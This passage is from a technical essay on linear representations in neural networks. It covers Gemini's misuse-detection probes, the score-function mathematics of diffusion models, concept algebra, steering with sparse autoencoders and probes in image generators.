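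Curved boundaries can break the guarantee. If every task asks whether x₁x₂ exceeds some threshold, the points (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.3, −0.4) have the same answer on every task, so an optimal network needn't distinguish them. The theorem extends to gently curved boundaries, where the noise is too small for the curvature to matter, but not to this product. When Vafidis and colleagues alternated product tasks with linear ones, the median r² on the held-out quadrant was still 0.94. A network trained partly on curved tasks can therefore still have a linear representation, though the linear tasks may have produced it here.

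For a safety filter, the assumption about noise is hard to judge. Uncertainty about what a user intends is noise in the variables, as the theorem requires, but the theorem doesn't cover noise added after f, such as garbled text that makes two different requests look alike. The labels must also depend on the concept, so the theorem covers topic only if topic affects the labels. A team can partly check whether the filter is close to optimal by testing whether about 30% of the prompts it gives a 30% chance of being harmful are harmful.

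### Probes as safeguards

Google has deployed probes on Gemini's hidden states to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares linear and nonlinear probes that detect requests related to cyberattacks. The probes read a layer halfway through the model. The table gives some of the results. The overall error covers nine test sets and gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests.

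| Classifier | Overall error | Harmful short prompts missed | Harmful long prompts missed | False alarms on long prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 6.18% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 8.63% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe with a sliding window | 2.64% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
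| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 2.04% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The best probes clearly beat the linear ones, but much of the difference comes from how they combine information across tokens. In a very long prompt, averaging dilutes a short harmful passage until the probe misses it. Taking the highest running average of the same linear readings catches nearly all of these prompts, but also raises many false alarms. The ordinary attention probe misses most of them even though it is nonlinear. On short prompts, where dilution matters less, the linear probes' miss rate is only a few percentage points higher than that of the nonlinear ones.

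An attention probe can read each hidden state linearly. In the basic form given in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), the probe uses one vector to score each token and another to determine how much that score counts. Both vectors are applied linearly to the hidden states, and only the weighting is nonlinear. Kramár and colleagues put a small nonlinear network before the attention step, so their results combine the effects of that network and of attention.

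Kramár and colleagues' linear probes may also have been poorly trained. On public datasets with the language model Gemma 2 9B, the best nonlinear probes had a median AUC of about 0.975. Logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944, but a linear probe trained with their setup reached only 0.814. They attribute the low score to settings tuned for larger probes. Their linear results for Gemini could be too low for the same reason.

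A cleaner comparison would give the linear and nonlinear probes the same input. *Telling FIBS* (2026) distinguishes a probe's capacity from the number of layers and tokens it reads, and trains linear probes and small nonlinear networks on the same single token. If both are well tuned, any gap in performance has to come from the nonlinearity.

Even a real gap wouldn't show that the underlying concepts lack directions. Suppose h represents the dose of a medicine along a straight line, and advice is harmful if the dose is too low or too high. A linear probe can recover the dose exactly, even though no linear probe can separate harmful from safe advice along that line.

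## Checking a diffusion model

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion outputs thousands of numbers at each step, so it doesn't have a reward model's problem of too few outputs. It is harder to determine which space is linear. A concept could have a direction in the noisy image the network receives, in its output or in the hidden states in between, and a result about one of these spaces may not hold for the others.

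### From noise to an image

Training uses pairs of clean and noisy images:

1. Take a clean image y and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Call the result x.
2. Give the network x, σ and usually a text prompt.
3. Minimise the squared distance between the network's output D(x) and y.

Many clean images could have produced the same x. Squared error is lowest at their average, so the ideal output is D(x) = E[y | x], which is blurry at high noise and sharp at low noise. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves x toward D(x) while lowering σ. The ideal denoiser also gives the score function, as Wang and Vastola (2023) set out in *The Hidden Linear Structure in Score-Based Models and its Application*:

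∇ log p(x) = (D(x) − x)/σ².

The score points from the noisy image toward the average of the clean images that could have produced it. A network that predicts the noise, x − D(x), provides the same information.

Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed image of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, which a separate decoder turns into pixels. Newer generators are transformers that work patch by patch. FLUX.1, an open text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, splits an image 1,024 pixels wide into 4,096 patches, each with a hidden state of width 3,072. After a final normalisation, one shared linear layer turns each patch's hidden state into 64 numbers. The output therefore determines at most 64 directions of the last hidden state at each patch, by the same counting argument as for other linear heads. These directions describe what one patch looks like. A smile or a painting style affects many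 patches at once, so adding outputs to each patch wouldn't give it a direction.

### The denoiser as a gradient

The ideal denoiser does have a close mathematical link to the softmax. Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues (2025), in *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models*, prove that the possible clean images behind a noisy one form an exponential family. Let q(y) be the probability density of clean images. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x) is proportional to q(y) exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²). Expanding the square gives three terms. The one in ‖x‖² doesn't depend on y, so it goes into the normalising term, which leaves

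p(y | x) = q(y) exp(−‖y‖²/2σ²) × exp(η·y − A(η)), with η = x/σ².

The natural parameter η is the noisy image divided by the noise variance, the statistic is the clean image, and A is the normalising term. In any exponential family, the gradient of A with respect to η is the average of the statistic. Here that average is E[y | x], which is the ideal denoiser. In the same way, the gradient of a softmax's normalising term is the average token vector. Writing A in terms of log p(x) gives the score formula above, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents as Tweedie's formula.

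Suppose a clean image is a single pixel, equally likely to be 1 or −1, and σ = 1. Given a noisy pixel x, the log-odds of 1 against −1 are 2x, and the denoiser outputs the average of the two values weighted by their probabilities.

| Noisy pixel x | Log-odds of 1 | Probability of 1 | D(x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.46 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 95% | 0.91 |

The log-odds rise in equal steps even though the output doesn't. For any two clean images y₁ and y₂, the log-odds are (y₁ − y₂)·x/σ² plus a constant, which is linear in the noisy image x.

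We learn very little about hidden layers from this. The natural parameter in a diffusion model is the input, whereas in a language model it is the final hidden state, which the network has to compute. The formula would hold for an ideal denoiser of any architecture, and two ideal denoisers could produce the same outputs from the same inputs with entirely different hidden states. Something similar happens in trained networks. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained models to draw two objects in a given spatial relation. All the models reached near-perfect accuracy, but models with random text embeddings used two attention heads to read the relation and the objects separately, while models with a pretrained text encoder read both from a single token. This isn't quite a case of one function computed in two ways, because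 the text encoders gave the models different inputs.

Unlike a scalar reward, the exponential family provides a measure of how much an edit changes. Adding a small vector δ to the noisy image x changes the distribution of clean images by a KL divergence of about δᵀCδ/2σ⁴, where C is the covariance of the clean images given x. But this measure may not match what people notice. Karczewski and colleagues used it to build a distance between images. Across 200 pairs of photographs, that distance had a correlation of about −0.07 with LPIPS, a learned measure of perceptual difference.

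### Concept algebra

Wang, Gui and colleagues look for linear structure in the output in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (2023). They represent a prompt c by its whole score function, s(x | c) = ∇ log p(x | c), and ask when each concept occupies its own subspace.

Their answer depends on an assumption called causal separability. Take two concepts, such as the style and the subject of a picture. An invertible, smooth change of variables must split the image into a style part, a subject part and a remainder. The three parts must be independent once we know the style and subject, and each of the first two must depend only on its own concept. The probability of the image is then a product:

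p(x | style, subject) = p(style part | style) × p(subject part | subject) × a factor that depends on neither.

Taking the logarithm and then the gradient turns the product into a sum:

s(x | style, subject) = s_style(x) + s_subject(x) + s₀(x).

Changing the style changes only the first term. If the concept has L values, the possible changes at each x span a subspace of at most L − 1 dimensions. This is because the style term for a prompt that leaves the style open is a weighted average of the terms for the individual styles, with weights that add up to 1.

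To edit one concept, Wang and colleagues do the following at each denoising step:

1. Run the network on the current noisy image with prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a man" and "a woman".
2. Subtract the first score from the others, and compute the matrix P that projects onto the space spanned by the differences.
3. Combine the scores for the original prompt and a new one: s_edit = (I − P) s(x | original) + P s(x | new).

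P depends on the noisy image, so the method has to recompute it at every step. The method therefore gives no fixed vector that a team could add to a hidden state, and it needs several runs of the network per step.

The theorem guarantees a subspace for each concept, but it doesn't guarantee that the subspaces are orthogonal. If we substitute the sum into step 3, the edited score has the new style and the old subject, plus an error of

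P(s_subject(x | new) − s_subject(x | original)).

The error is zero if the two subspaces are at right angles. In a two-pixel image where style controls the first pixel and subject controls the second, the edit is exact. If subject instead controls the sum of the two pixels, its score has equal components along both, and the projection replaces its component along the first pixel with the new prompt's. The same overlap made nulling length damage correctness in the reward example. Under causal separability, adding s(x | "a woman") − s(x | "a man") would change a picture of a man without this error, but only if we know that the original prompt specifies a man.

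The assumption must also hold for noisy images at every noise level. In the second two-pixel case, independent noise on each pixel makes the first pixel and the sum correlated, so the split no longer satisfies the assumption even if it did for clean images.

In experiments with Stable Diffusion, concept algebra changed dogs into cats and smiling faces into gloomy ones in randomly chosen prompts. In a harder test, Wang and colleagues combined seven styles with seven unlikely subjects, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting. Ten raters chose the image that best matched both the style and the subject. They preferred concept algebra 47.6% of the time, direct prompting 16.2%, and a method that adds the style's score without a projection 16.4%. They judged all three bad in the remaining 19.8%. Concept algebra also used the original prompt alone for the first 20% of steps to preserve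 the subject, which may account for some of its advantage.

The prompt "a portrait of a mathematician" almost always produced men. Replacing the sex component of its score with the one from the score for "a person" produced some men and some women. For a portrait of a nurse, averaging the scores for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse" produced androgynous figures rather than a mix of men and women. This happened because the average of two scores is the gradient of log √(p₁p₂), and √(p₁p₂) is high only for images that are plausible under both prompts.

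The method failed in a case where causal separability is not expected to hold. Wang and colleagues computed a sex subspace from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass", but could not use it to change the nurse in an image into a man. Male deer have antlers and men don't, so no part of an image shows sex independently of species. This resembles model B, where formality had opposite directions in good and poor answers.

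### Nearly linear scores at high noise

A second result about the output also uses the word "linear", but it concerns pixels, not concepts. If clean images followed a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, the score would be exactly

(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(μ − x),

which is a linear function of the noisy image, plus a constant. Real images are far from Gaussian, but heavy noise hides the difference. In the one-pixel example, the ideal denoiser is tanh(x/σ²) and the Gaussian formula gives x/(1 + σ²). With σ = 10 and x = 20, the two outputs are 0.197 and 0.198. With σ = 0.5 and x = 0.2, they are 0.66 and 0.16.

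Wang and Vastola compared this formula with networks trained on three sets of small images. Above a noise level of about 1.08, the formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the networks' scores. The researchers could therefore replace the early steps of sampling with the formula, which reduced the number of network evaluations by 15–30% and worsened a standard measure of image quality by less than 3%.

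This doesn't show that the network has a direction for smiling, because the formula uses only the mean and covariance of the training images and would fit regardless of the network's hidden states. The 99% is also less impressive than it looks, because at high noise most of the score points back along the added noise. The small remainder could still contain much of what distinguishes one image from another.

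If the Gaussian formula also holds separately for the images that match each of two prompts, the difference between the two prompts' scores approaches (μ₁ − μ₂)/σ² as the noise grows. This points along the difference between the two average images, regardless of x. The subspace that concept algebra uses for a concept should therefore be nearly the same for every image early in sampling and vary between images later.

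### Directions in current transformers

Results about hidden layers have to come from experiments. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) tested whether one direction covers a concept's whole range of values. They gave FLUX.1 prompts for five ordered stages of a concept, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and used the same starting noise for each. They recorded the update that an influential block adds to each patch's hidden state, then drew a line from the first stage to the last and measured how far the middle stages were from it.

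At the middle stages, the part of the change orthogonal to the line was more than 0.4 of the total for every concept, and typically more than 0.7. Butt and colleagues conclude that at most 30% of the change lies along the line. If their measure is a ratio of lengths, as its name suggests, 30% is too low. The two parts are at right angles, so an orthogonal part of 0.7 leaves √(1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.71 along the line.

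The result counts against a single direction for curliness but is compatible with a sum of directions. If wavy hair has its own feature, active only in the middle of the range, the states for straight, wavy and coily hair form a triangle even though each is a sum of concept vectors.

They also compared steering along a line with steering along a fitted curve. On held-out images, the curve explained only 53% of the change in activations and the line 38%. Images steered along the curve were closer to those made by prompting for each stage, with a distance score (FID) of 28.6, compared with 47.9 for the line. Steering along the line tended to keep hair straight and then suddenly make it curly. But the linear baseline may have been weak. The best line through the fitted curve for hair captured 75% of the curve's variation, yet the linear method's predictions had a cosine of only 0.20 with the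 actual changes, compared with 0.88 for the curve. A team that wants to steer gradually can run the same check by prompting for the middle values and seeing whether the line passes near the resulting activations.

Experiments with sparse autoencoders suggest that a single direction is often enough to change one value to another. In *D-Scope* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two one-step image generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. To choose a feature for an edit such as "red dress", they compared the text with the image patches that activate each feature most. Contrastive retrieval first subtracts the text embedding of "dress" so that the search targets "red". They then added the feature's direction to the patches inside the dress, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same.

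The table gives the average gain in similarity between the edited region and the target text, multiplied by 1,000. The averages are over 1,000 edits and 15 autoencoders per generator. The reference edit uses the difference in activations between the original image and one made from the target prompt.

| Generator | Reference edit | Feature chosen directly | Feature chosen by contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
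| SANA-Sprint | 38.8 | 21.8 | 30.6 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 29.0 | 17.9 | 19.9 |
| SANA, the multi-step teacher of SANA-Sprint | 34.8 | 19.8 | 28.4 |

The best autoencoders reached 86% of the reference edit's gain. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Xu and colleagues used whichever strength gave each edit the highest gain. Choosing the best of several strengths would give a positive average even for a useless direction, and their main comparison includes no random directions. The gap between the last two columns is better evidence, since they chose the strength the same way for both methods. In the two SANA models, about 9 points of the gain depended on the choice of feature.

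They also found that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still be of little value. One explained 99.97% of the variance but used only 1.5% of its features. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, had a similar problem with FLUX.1, where a few dozen directions contain most of the variance. Equalising the variance of the principal components reduced the share of features that never activated from more than 99% to less than 30%.

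Their steering results show that a direction's effect depends on the prompt. A feature for anime style changed the image for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Timing also mattered. Steering all seven denoising steps caused visible flaws, so they steered only the first five. A team should test a direction on unrelated prompts and at several noise levels before relying on it.

### Bottlenecks and probes in older networks

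Earlier diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, used a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a small bottleneck and then enlarges it. Adding a fixed vector at the bottleneck can change what an image shows. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) adds a smile to a face this way. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) tests whether such a vector must be computed separately for each image and noise level. It compares a direction computed for one image, an average over 20 images, and an average over both images and denoising steps. All three had almost the same effect, though the evidence is two edited faces.

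Shortcuts in a U-Net carry information around the bottleneck, as *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) points out, so removing a concept at the bottleneck may leave it in the image. Transformers such as FLUX.1 have no such bottleneck, so we can't use these results to choose which of their layers to edit.

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, fitted linear probes to Stable Diffusion's attention layers. One probe predicted which pixels belong to the main object, and another predicted depth. The labels came from other networks run on the finished images. On 371 test images, the object probe's predictions matched the labels with a Dice coefficient of 0.85 (1 is a perfect match), compared with at most 0.30 for probes on a network with random weights. The depth probe's error was 0.47, compared with at least 0.95 for probes on the random network. The probes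 could outline the main object by the second of 15 denoising steps, when the image still looked like noise to a person.

They then changed the hidden states until the object probe's reading matched a shifted outline, and let the network finish the image. The object in the new image overlapped with the shifted outline by 0.69, compared with 0.46 without the intervention. So later computation uses something along the probe's directions. The intervention adjusted each position separately over the first five steps, rather than adding one vector. Adjusting positions separately suits a concept that has a value at each point in the image.

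### After tuning on preferences

Reward tuning a diffusion model can mean training it to generate images that people prefer, which keeps its large output. It can also mean turning the generator into a reward model that outputs one score, which brings back the concerns about collapse. No published study appears to have tracked a named concept direction through either process.

*DiT-Reward* (2026) comes closest for the second. It puts a reward head with about 10 million parameters on the image generator SD3.5-Large. With the generator frozen, the head predicted preferences well, and training the whole network added 5.3 to 9.5 percentage points on four tests. The original hidden states therefore contain much of the needed information, and tuning changes them usefully. We can't tell from accuracy whether tuning preserved directions for other concepts, and a head of that size isn't a linear probe.

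*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) adds trainable tokens to frozen generators, including FLUX.1-dev, and uses them to predict how much people will like the finished image. The predictions were accurate even at high noise levels.

Two of the earlier experiments give indirect evidence that directions can survive other kinds of retraining. Xu and colleagues reused the autoencoders from SANA-Sprint for the SANA teacher, where the chosen features achieved on average 82% of the reference gain, compared with 79% in SANA-Sprint. Butt and colleagues fitted their curves on the one-step version of FLUX.1, and the curves still explained 52% of the change in activations in FLUX.1-dev, which takes 50 steps. But training on a reward pushes a network toward different images, so a team should still run the before-and-after probe test suggested for reward models, at a fixed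 noise level.

### Generators that end in a softmax

Some diffusion models generate text by starting from masked text and filling in many tokens in parallel over several steps. They predict each token through a softmax over the vocabulary, so the original identifiability argument applies to their last layer, with the partly masked text as the input. Earlier layers again have to be checked by experiment. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders on these layers, separately for masked and unmasked positions, and steers by adding a feature's direction at every denoising step.

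Conversely, some image generators aren't diffusion models. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied three networks that each use the same weights to generate text and images, one token at a time. They computed a steering vector from 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and added it while the network was generating an image. In one network, UniAR, vectors computed from text were on average 84% as effective at steering images as vectors computed from images, and vectors computed from images were 74% as effective at steering text as vectors computed from text.

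This transfer doesn't follow from the softmax proof, which doesn't require a concept to have the same direction in text and images. Emotion vectors transferred well both ways, but vectors for left and right failed in most settings, including some where the vector came from the same kind of token it was steering.
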